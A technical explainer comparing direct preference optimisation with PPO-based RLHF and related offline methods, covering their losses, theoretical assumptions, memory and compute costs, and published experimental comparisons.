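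Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that the chosen answer can therefore become less probable during training. Suppose the policy in the worked pair gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −43 and the rejected one −48. The log-ratios would be −1 and −4, so both answers would be less probable than under the reference model, but the loss would again be 0.55. The probability taken from both answers has to go to other texts, and the loss doesn't determine which.

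Lambert also notes that in DPO, the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ determine how far the best policy lies from the reference model. PPO limits the policy's movement by applying the KL penalty to each newly generated answer, and some PPO systems adjust the penalty's strength during training.

### Which operations remain

Of the six operations in a PPO iteration, DPO keeps two.

| PPO operation | In DPO |
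|---|---|
| Generate answers with the policy | Removed, because the dataset contains the answers |
| Score them with the reward model | Removed, because the implicit reward replaces the score |
| Compare with the reference model | Kept, as a forward pass over both stored answers |
| Forecast with the critic | Removed, because DPO uses no advantages |
| Update the policy | Kept, on both answers of each pair |
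| Update the critic | Removed |

DPO also makes the earlier stage of training a reward model unnecessary.

DPO can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training, because neither the stored answers nor the reference model will change. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the non-profit institute's training software, describes a program that computes them for the whole dataset, stores them and removes the reference model from memory. The policy is then the only model left, as in SFT. PPO can't compute them in advance, because the policy writes the answers during training.

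Direct preference optimisation still needs preference pairs. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. The researchers note that in practice teams would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from other models. If the SFT model behind a dataset isn't available, the researchers first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. This brings the reference model closer to the dataset's answers but requires an extra round of SFT.

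### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

In the sentiment experiment, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An SFT version of GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening, and an existing sentiment classifier labelled every pair. The classifier provided the true reward, so the team could measure it directly. They did 22 training runs across several methods, with four KL targets for PPO and four values of $\beta$ for DPO. Every 100 steps, they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

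DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version couldn't have an inaccurate reward model, so it fell short because PPO, as the team ran it, didn't find the best policy for its own objective. This is good evidence that DPO optimises well on a short and simple task, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a better PPO setup would have closed.

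In a summarisation test, DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J and learned from OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. With the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At high temperatures PPO's results fell to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

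The team also compared summaries from DPO and from the SFT model directly with PPO's best ones.

| Judge | DPO preferred to PPO | SFT preferred to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% |
| GPT-4, asked for important points and concision | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-4, asked for important points only | 47% | 27% |

The human figure for DPO comes from 272 judgements by volunteers, mostly Stanford students. Chance could move it by about six points either way, so the preference for DPO is probably real but small. GPT-4's verdict depended on how its instructions were worded, and with the simpler wording it picked PPO slightly more often. Rafailov and colleagues used the other wording for their main results because it agreed better with people overall, and because GPT-4 tended to pick long, repetitive summaries with the simpler one. In the last column's comparison, people preferred PPO to SFT, its starting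 point, only 57% of the time, so PPO had gained about as much over SFT as DPO gained over PPO.

Both policies then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. At temperature zero, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the dataset's own summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time.

**Dialogue.** The third task used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia model. They instead used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, in which a fine-tuned model wrote 128 answers to each query and a reward model picked the best. DPO matched or beat this proxy. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the dataset. Best-of-128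 is a demanding standard, but the result does not directly show how DPO compares with PPO in dialogue.

The GPT-4 judgements contain errors. In one published example, the user asks for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's chosen answer is 11. GPT-4 marked that answer as correct and rejected DPO's, which began with nine and then rambled.

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "computationally lightweight", but their paper does not report training time, GPU-hours or memory, even in its appendices. The instructions published with their code list training times for Pythia 2.8B on four 80 GB A100s, about 1.5 hours for SFT and 2.75 hours for DPO, but give no figure for PPO. The paper also reports good results with "virtually no tuning", though according to Lambert, other groups took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked well.

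### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under ideal conditions. It doesn't show that they give equal results on a finite dataset. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states the conditions in a theorem. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data contain the true share $\alpha$ of people who prefer $y_w$, the model is expressive enough and training is perfect, then both methods arrive at

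$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor on the right is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so the recorded share is 100% and the factor is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$. For such a pair alone, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no margin is best. In practice, the margin is limited because training stops and all pairs share the same weights. A reward model has the same difficulty with single labels, but its scores are finite once its training stops. RLHF then has a second stage, which DPO lacks, where the KL penalty can still balance those scores.

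The factor multiplies whatever ratio the reference model started with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from this that the equivalence holds only if the reference model is good enough. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 6 higher than the chosen one, and the true reward favours the chosen answer by 0.3, with $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy narrows the gap by 3, leaving the rejected answer $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. This is a fair warning about both methods, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's best policy does the same. It is less convincing as an argument against the equivalence, because the cancellation of $Z(x)$ doesn't require the best policy to favour the chosen answer, and with unlimited labels the DPO loss is lowest at that same gap.

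The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when people's preferences are consistent. If response A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A scores one point above B and B one point above C, so A must score two points above C and beat it 88% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores exist exactly when, for every three responses, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero, and that a larger model cannot remove the error when they don't. RLHF's reward model normally makes the same assumption, so its failure distorts both methods and doesn't by itself explain a difference between them.

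DPO and RL can produce different results when the policy is limited. The closed-form solution behind DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, which no real network can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with an average reward of 2, and can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's.

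Now suppose that almost all comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO correctly learns that the first is better by one point, and sets $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$ to fit this. With $\beta = 2$, the probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. The best answer is now the least probable, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88, even with unlimited and accurate labels. RLHF with the true reward would make $\theta$ negative, because it averages the reward over the answers that the policy gives, regardless of how often people compared them. Language models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows only that the failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues confirm that the two methods agree when the policy can represent the true reward.

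Data coverage matters because DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy that raises the third answer to 90% has the same DPO loss as one that leaves it at 1%, if the ratio between the first two stays the same. During PPO training, a policy that gave the third answer 90% would generate it nine times out of ten, and the KL penalty would lower the reward each time.

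Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every answer that any possible policy might give. For online RLHF, it is enough to cover the policies close to the reference model, because the KL penalty, measured on fresh answers, keeps the trained policy close to that model. Without full coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

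These are guarantees about the worst case, and what happens to answers outside the dataset depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues show that when it generalises well, DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise that of a better answer outside the dataset. The probability can move to a worse answer if the network generalises poorly.

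## How much do offline methods save?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs half as much memory for its models as PPO and almost two thirds less arithmetic per answer token. The total saving on a run depends more on how many answers each method processes and on whether someone else has already produced the preference pairs.

### Half the memory

DPO trains the policy and runs a frozen reference model. With 7 billion parameters per model, the policy takes 112 GB and the reference model 14 GB, before activations. The total of 126 GB is exactly half of PPO's 252 GB, because PPO holds two trained models and two frozen ones. Sharding the models over several GPUs doesn't change this ratio.

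If a program computes the reference log-probabilities in advance, as Ai2's does, it stores only one number per answer. These numbers take up 0.8 MB for 100,000 pairs, and the memory for model data falls to 112 GB, the same as for SFT.

The table gives the model data on each of eight GPUs, with the same assumptions as the earlier table for PPO.

| Sharding | PPO, GB | DPO, GB | DPO with stored log-probabilities, GB |
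|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 126 | 112 |
| Stage 1 | 105 | 52.5 | 38.5 |
| Stage 2 | 80.5 | 40.3 | 26.3 |
| Stage 3 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 14 |

Storing the log-probabilities saves 11% of memory without sharding but 35% at stage 2, where every GPU would otherwise keep a full copy of the reference model. On the 48 GB A40s that the RAFT team used, PPO doesn't fit at stage 2. DPO fits and leaves 7.7 GB for activations, or 21.7 GB with stored log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that removing the reference model doubles the available memory. That is plausible for the free space on a nearly full GPU, as in this example, but total memory use falls by much less than half. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the guide puts the saving at about 140 GB across the cluster, or 2 bytes per parameter.

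Ai2 stored the reference model's log-probabilities when it trained the 70-billion-parameter model in its open *Tulu 3* family (2024) with DPO. By the byte count, this reduces the model data from 1,260 to 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 GPUs of 80 GB instead of 16. Besta and colleagues note that teams often shrink the reference model by storing it in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 3.5 GB. With LoRA, as in Dynamic LoRA, the reference model takes no extra memory.

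DPO needs more memory for activations than SFT because each training example contains two answers. Standard programs join the chosen and rejected answers into one batch, which doubles the number of texts the GPU processes at once. The Tulu 3 team ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model separately to lower peak memory.

The model's final outputs also take up memory. At every token, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two texts of 1,024 tokens each, it computes 262 million scores, which take up 1 GB as 32-bit numbers, and computing gradients can require further copies. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) points out that logits can dominate memory use in models with large vocabularies.

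### A third of the arithmetic

DPO uses $8N$ FLOPs for each token of a stored answer ($2N$ for the reference model and $6N$ for the update), while PPO uses $22N$ per token if it makes one pass over each batch. But a preference pair has two answers, so if all answers are the same length, DPO uses 73% as much compute on a pair as PPO uses on one generated answer.

Storing the reference log-probabilities also saves arithmetic when training makes several passes over the data. Three passes take $3 \times 8N = 24N$ per token if the reference model runs each time, and $3 \times 6N + 2N = 20N$ if it runs only once.

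DPO reduces running time by a larger factor than it reduces arithmetic, because it doesn't decode. In the earlier example of 64 answers with 1,000 tokens each, PPO took 72.8 GPU-seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO would take 23 GPU-seconds to train on 64 stored answers of that length, so PPO takes 3.2 times as long. If one of the answers has 8,000 tokens instead, PPO takes 136 GPU-seconds and DPO takes 26, and the ratio rises to 5.3.

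DPO takes 2.7 times as much compute as SFT per token of answer length, $16N$ for a pair against $6N$ for an SFT example. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes over the data on a single H100 took an estimated 32.6 hours for DPO and 11.0 hours for SFT, a ratio of 3.0. Those runs used gradient checkpointing, which adds about $2N$ to a training pass, and LoRA, which removes about $2N$, so the predicted ratio remains 2.7. If both methods trained on the same prompts, the difference in compute accounts for most of the difference in time.

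A team can reduce the computation further by skipping part of it. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* describes a method that randomly selects how much of each answer to process, which tokens to use for the implicit reward, and which of the two answers to send through the backward pass. Computing gradients for only one answer per pair would reduce the arithmetic from $16N$ to $12N$, or from $12N$ to $8N$ with stored log-probabilities, making training 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The paper's title reports a 1.4-fold speedup. Accuracy fell slightly on average.

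### Why the GPU-hours were close in AlpacaFarm

One early comparison seems to contradict these counts. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed for preference training in which language models stand in for human labellers, and used it to train LLaMA 7B with several methods, including PPO and DPO. In the simulated evaluation, the PPO and DPO models each beat OpenAI's Davinci003 46.8% of the time.

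| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 A100s | 4 A100s |
| Time | Under 2 hours | Under 3 hours |
| GPU-hours | Under 16 | Under 12 |
| Answers processed | 20,000–41,000 | 20,000 |
| Passes over the data | 2 per batch | 1 |

PPO's time is short because the model's performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps that Dubois and colleagues scheduled. After that, the reward kept rising while the quality of the answers fell. At 512 answers per step, the full schedule came to about 200,000 answers. If 80 steps took close to two hours, all 390 would have taken almost 10 hours, or 78 GPU-hours. The shorter time is a fair measure of what it takes to reach the best model, but to find the peak, a team has to train past it and evaluate several versions.

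DPO's time also looks long for the amount of arithmetic it required. With two passes over each batch, PPO needs $34N$ FLOPs per token, so by this count it did 4 to 9 times as much arithmetic as DPO. Suppose each prompt and answer totaled 500 tokens, which is probably an overestimate because the team limited answers to 300 tokens in its evaluation. At half the A100's rated peak, DPO's arithmetic would take about 1 GPU-hour and PPO's between 4 and 9. Unless DPO took far less than its three-hour maximum, its program left the GPUs idle for most of the run. The similar times therefore reflect early stopping and the software used as much as the two methods.

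The PPO figure doesn't include training the reward model. Dubois and colleagues estimated the time from the number of PPO steps and didn't report a separate time for the reward model, which was trained on the same 10,000 pairs as DPO. Training the reward model takes $6N$ operations per token, three quarters as many as DPO. At the speed of the DPO run, this would add at most 9 GPU-hours and raise the upper estimate for PPO to 25, about twice that for DPO. A team that already has a suitable reward model doesn't need to repeat this training.

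### What later measurements add

Recent papers report DPO's running time more often than they compare it fairly with PPO's. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) give one of the few direct comparisons. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight A100s until the models' answers reached a 65% win rate in a dialogue test. DPO took 48 GPU-hours, while PPO took 67, including generation, or 1.4 times as long.

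These hours don't fit the paper's other figures. According to Abas and colleagues, DPO needed 3.6 billion preference tokens to reach that win rate. For a 7-billion-parameter model at $8N$ per token, that is

$$3.6 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 10^9 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

To do this in 48 GPU-hours, each A100 would have to run at 3.7 times its rated peak. Even with LoRA and stored log-probabilities, which reduce the count to about $4N$, it would have to run at nearly twice that peak. The paper's carbon emission estimates for DPO and PPO are also double what its own assumptions give for these hours. The ratio of 1.4 may be right, but these discrepancies make it weak evidence.

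Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, trained baseline models with both methods for another purpose and reported the training times.

| Dataset | DPO with LoRA | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 150 minutes on one A40 | 106 minutes on one A100 |
| Helpful and harmless conversations | 152 minutes on one A40 | 29 minutes on four A100s |

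PPO appears faster here, but an A100 has about twice the rated arithmetic speed of an A40, and Rashid and colleagues stopped PPO after 10,000 generated answers, while DPO made a full pass over its dataset. The table mainly shows that stopping PPO early shortens its run. A proper measurement of the saving would use the same model and GPUs for both methods, train each to the same quality, and include the reward model's computation. None of these three comparisons does that, so the counts of bytes and operations remain a better guide than the measured ratios.

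The compute used for DPO also adds up when a team has to search for good settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 8,454 H100-hours of DPO training, totaled over many runs with different settings, for 13 combinations of model and dataset. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Because DPO uses more memory than SFT, the team kept a full copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on every GPU during SFT but switched to stage 3 sharding for DPO.

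Testing the finished models took another 3,395 GPU-hours, 29% of the total, and a training method that uses less compute does not reduce this part. For the smallest model on one dataset, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training took 234. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, evaluating one model took 36 to 44 hours, longer than training it with DPO.

### Removing the reference model

ORPO and SimPO, two of the best-known offline methods after DPO, drop the reference model that DPO uses. Both score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, as RRHF does. Below, $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

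**SimPO**, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(p_w - p_l) - \gamma\big).$$

The target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen answer's score should exceed the other's. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the chosen answer's score has to be more than 0.5 higher before the loss falls below $\log 2$. Averaging over tokens also prevents a long answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens.

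For a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO needs 112 GB of memory. Training on a pair of answers takes $12N$ FLOPs per token of answer length. DPO with stored log-probabilities needs the same memory and the same compute on every pass, plus $4N$ FLOPs per token once to run the reference model. SimPO therefore saves memory only compared with a DPO program that keeps the reference model loaded.

Removing the reference model can save only a modest amount of memory. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports that, on eight H100s with a Llama 3 base model, peak memory per GPU was 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, or 10% less. If this was the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO's model data would take 18 GB per GPU with full sharding and 46 GB at stage 2. Activations, logits and other temporary data would fill the remaining 31 to 59 GB, and removing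 the reference model does little to reduce them.

**ORPO**, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in the same year, also removes the separate SFT stage. It turns each average log-probability into odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and adds a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\Big), \qquad o = \frac{e^{p}}{1-e^{p}}.$$

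Suppose the chosen answer scores −1.0 and the rejected one −1.2. Their average token probabilities are 0.37 and 0.30, and their odds are 0.58 and 0.43. The logarithm of the ratio of the odds is 0.30, so the preference term before weighting is $-\log\sigma(0.30)$, or 0.55. The SFT term uses a log-probability that the program has already computed, so it needs no extra pass through the model.

ORPO needs the same memory as SimPO and also takes $12N$ for a pair. Running SFT once on the chosen answers and then DPO takes $6N + 16N = 22N$, so ORPO saves 45% for a team that would otherwise do both. The saving is smaller if ORPO needs more passes over the data, and a team that downloads a model already trained with SFT has no SFT stage to skip.

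A reference model can also be much larger than the policy. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 33-billion-parameter reference model. The method compares the two models' probabilities at each token and trains only on the 40% of tokens where the comparison suggests the most room for improvement. Selecting those tokens still requires a forward pass over all of them, and the reference model's pass takes $2 \times 33 = 66$ billion FLOPs per token. With the policy's 18 billion, the total is 3.5 times that of DPO with a 3-billion-parameter reference model, even though the method trains on fewer tokens. Dong reports that it produces better models.

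### Removing the pairs

**KTO**, from Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad. The data can come from a thumbs-up button, for instance, and nobody has to compare two answers to the same prompt. Using DPO's log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$, the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_g\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a good answer,} \\ \lambda_b\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{for a bad one.} \end{cases}$$

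The weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ can correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. The baseline $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model. The loss falls when a good answer's log-ratio rises above this baseline or a bad answer's log-ratio drops below it.

KTO makes the data cheaper to collect, but training takes more compute per answer than DPO. KTO keeps the reference model, so it needs the same 126 GB as DPO. It also has to estimate $z_0$, normally by combining each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the batch and running both models over the result. These two forward passes add $4N$ to the usual $8N$, for a total of $12N$ per answer. Two answers therefore take $24N$, 50% more than a DPO pair.

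**IPO**, from Azar and colleagues (2023), changes only the shape of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens. IPO instead sets a finite target for the gap, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$, and penalises the policy for exceeding it. IPO's loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO's, so it needs the same amount of memory and arithmetic.

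| Method | Training example | Model data for 7 billion parameters | FLOPs per token of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO | Pair | 126 GB | $16N$ |
| DPO or IPO, stored log-probabilities | Pair | 112 GB | $12N$, plus $4N$ once |
| SimPO | Pair | 112 GB | $12N$ |
| ORPO | Pair | 112 GB | $12N$, including SFT |
| KTO | One answer | 126 GB | $12N$ |

### Who pays for the pairs?

The figures so far exclude the work of building the dataset. Offline methods still require someone to generate answers and decide which are better, but that work happens before the training run instead of during it.

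In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. The paper doesn't report how long this took, but in another experiment the same model wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions in about 4 hours on eight A100s. At that rate, about 10,000 answers per GPU-hour, the 20,000 answers for the preference pairs would take about 2 GPU-hours. Crowdworkers labelled the pairs for $3,000. The simulated labellers cost $6 per 1,000 pairs, or $60 for the whole set, at 2023 model prices.

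PPO also needs labelled pairs to train its reward model. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human work. If a team uses human labels directly for DPO and wants the pairs to be written by its own model, it has to pay labellers again for each new model.

Labelling by machine avoids that expense but takes computing. *M3PO* (2025) describes a way to build preference pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Generating and scoring the candidate answers took 10 GPU-hours on A100s, and DPO training with LoRA took another 10, so making the pairs doubled the total GPU time.

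### A small budget

DPO can save a lot of computing or none, depending on where the pairs come from. The table compares DPO and PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and answers of 1,000 tokens each. DPO makes one pass over 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 answers. PPO generates 100,000 answers, makes one pass over each batch and uses an existing reward model of the same size as the main model. As before, the table assumes that A100s run at half their rated peak, that answers are generated in batches of 64 and that they all end together. For PPO, the labelling column gives the time for scoring answers with the reward model.

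| GPU-hours | Generate | Label | Train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 31.6 |
| DPO, existing pairs | – | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DPO, two new answers per prompt, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| DPO, two new answers per prompt, 70-billion-parameter judge | 6.7 | 24.9 | 10.0 | 41.6 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight new answers, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 26.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |

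With an existing dataset, DPO takes 68% less computing than PPO. If the team generates new pairs from two answers per prompt, the saving falls to 39%. A large language model acting as judge can take more computing than the training, even without counting any explanation it writes. Generating eight answers and keeping only the best and worst also makes DPO take more computing than PPO, because the team generates six answers per prompt that it never trains on.

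Reuse quickly restores the advantage. If $n$ training runs share the same pairs, the cost per run is

$$C = \frac{\text{cost of making the pairs}}{n} + 10.0 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

With the 70-billion-parameter judge, making the pairs takes 31.6 GPU-hours. If two runs use the same pairs, each run takes 25.8 GPU-hours including its share of the pair-making, which is already less than PPO. With ten runs, the figure falls to 13.2. The runs can try different settings or train different models. If a team requires pairs made from each model's own answers, only runs of that model can share them, and each new round of pairs adds the compute needed to make it.

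The budget somewhat favors PPO because it assumes that all answers finish at the same time. In practice, PPO has to wait for the longest answers in every batch, while a program that generates pairs from a fixed policy can use continuous batching and wait only once, at the end of the dataset.

DPO can still be the better choice when creating new pairs makes it take more computing time than PPO, because it needs less memory. Generating, labelling and training are separate jobs, as in RAFT, so the models don't all have to be in memory at once. Even the 46.7 GPU-hour version of DPO could run on eight A40s with stage 2 sharding, which don't have enough memory for PPO with four full-size models.

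## What is lost when the model does not sample during training?

Offline training never tests the new answers that its updates make more probable. In comparisons from 2024, online training usually produced better models than offline training on the same preference data. The gap was smallest on a set of general benchmarks, at less than a point, and largest on a programming contest, where PPO solved 22% of the problems and DPO solved none. The methods seldom used equal amounts of computing, and no single explanation fits all the results.

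### How probability moves to answers outside the data

Suppose a model can give a short, medium or long answer to a prompt, with probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Its only parameter is $\theta$, which is 0 in the reference model. The dataset has one preference pair, in which the medium answer beat the short one. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\theta)$, so training raises $\theta$.

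| $\theta$ | Short | Medium | Long | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.13 |

The loss falls at every step, yet the probability of the preferred medium answer drops by about two thirds. Most of that probability moves to the long answer, which appears in no pair. The update makes the medium answer more probable relative to the short one, and because all three answers depend on the same parameter, it increases the long answer's relative probability even more. A real network has billions of parameters, but its answers also share them, so training on one text changes the probability of similar texts.

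If the long answer is bad, DPO doesn't correct the mistake, because it never processes that answer. PPO at $\theta = 1$ would write it two times out of three and have the reward model score it. If the scores are 0, 1 and 0, the average reward falls from 0.33 to 0.24 and 0.12 down the table, so PPO would go back to $\theta = 0$. But sampling helps only if the scores are right. A reward model that had learned from the pair that longer is better might give scores of 0, 1 and 2, and PPO with $\beta = 1$ would then settle at $\theta = 1$, where the long answer has 66.5%.

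*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. With perfect optimisation, every policy that PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty prevents it from reaching some of the policies that minimise that loss. In an experiment with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from learning to produce them.

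Moving to an unseen answer can also be correct, as it would be here if people did prefer longer answers. Song and colleagues simulated such a case by describing 100 answers with 16 features each and drawing the preference pairs only from the first 50. DPO and an online method both learned to favour the best answer, which was not in any pair. When the answers had no features in common, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen answers, though it had no information about their quality.

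Language models trained on real preference data also become less likely to produce the preferred answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the probability of the preferred answers in its datasets during training. That probability fell in both online and offline runs, but it fell more in the offline ones.

### One loss with stored or fresh answers

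PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in the source of the answers, and PPO also uses a critic, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sampling during training. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied only the source, training every policy with the IPO loss on pairs of answers taken either from a fixed dataset or from the current policy.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model took the place of human judges and relabelled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful conversations, harmless conversations and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The offline method trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first used them to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh answers. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information. The policies also had 770 million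 parameters, and the large preference model judged their answers against those of a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Online training also generally did better when Tang and colleagues compared the methods at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model.

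A KL divergence budget does not measure how much computing a method uses. For each pair, the online method needs $24N$ FLOPs per token of answer length, 1.5 times the $16N$ that offline IPO needs, because it also has to generate two answers ($4N$) and have the preference model read them ($4N$). This excludes the time lost in decoding and the training of the preference model. However, Tang and colleagues ran the online method for 4,000 steps with one group of settings, and the offline method for up to 20,000 steps with several learning rates and values of $\beta$. If the batches were the same size, the longest offline runs used 3.3 times as much computing as the online ones. The offline method's lower peak is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of computing or tuning.

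The evidence is also limited because the judge was a model, the prompts came from the training data, and the policies were small even for 2024.

### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 2024 study from Ai2 and the University of Washington, compared the two methods on a larger model and a wider range of tests. The team started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and trained it on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. Each score below is an average across six benchmark categories. The starting SFT model scored 56.8.

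| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, a difference the team reports as statistically significant. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that lead comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower on safety.

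PPO did less arithmetic than DPO by a count of FLOPs, but it took much longer to run. DPO made three passes over the pairs, for $48N$ FLOPs per token of answer length. PPO made one pass over the prompts, for $22N$, and its reward model took another $12N$. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days with a pod of 256 TPUs (Google's AI processors), plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took 9 hours on a pod of either 128 or 256.

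PPO was slow because generation took over 95% of its training time, with only 64 prompts in each batch. The team tried larger batches:

| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 | 61.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 | 61.4 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 | 61.1 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 | 61.1 |

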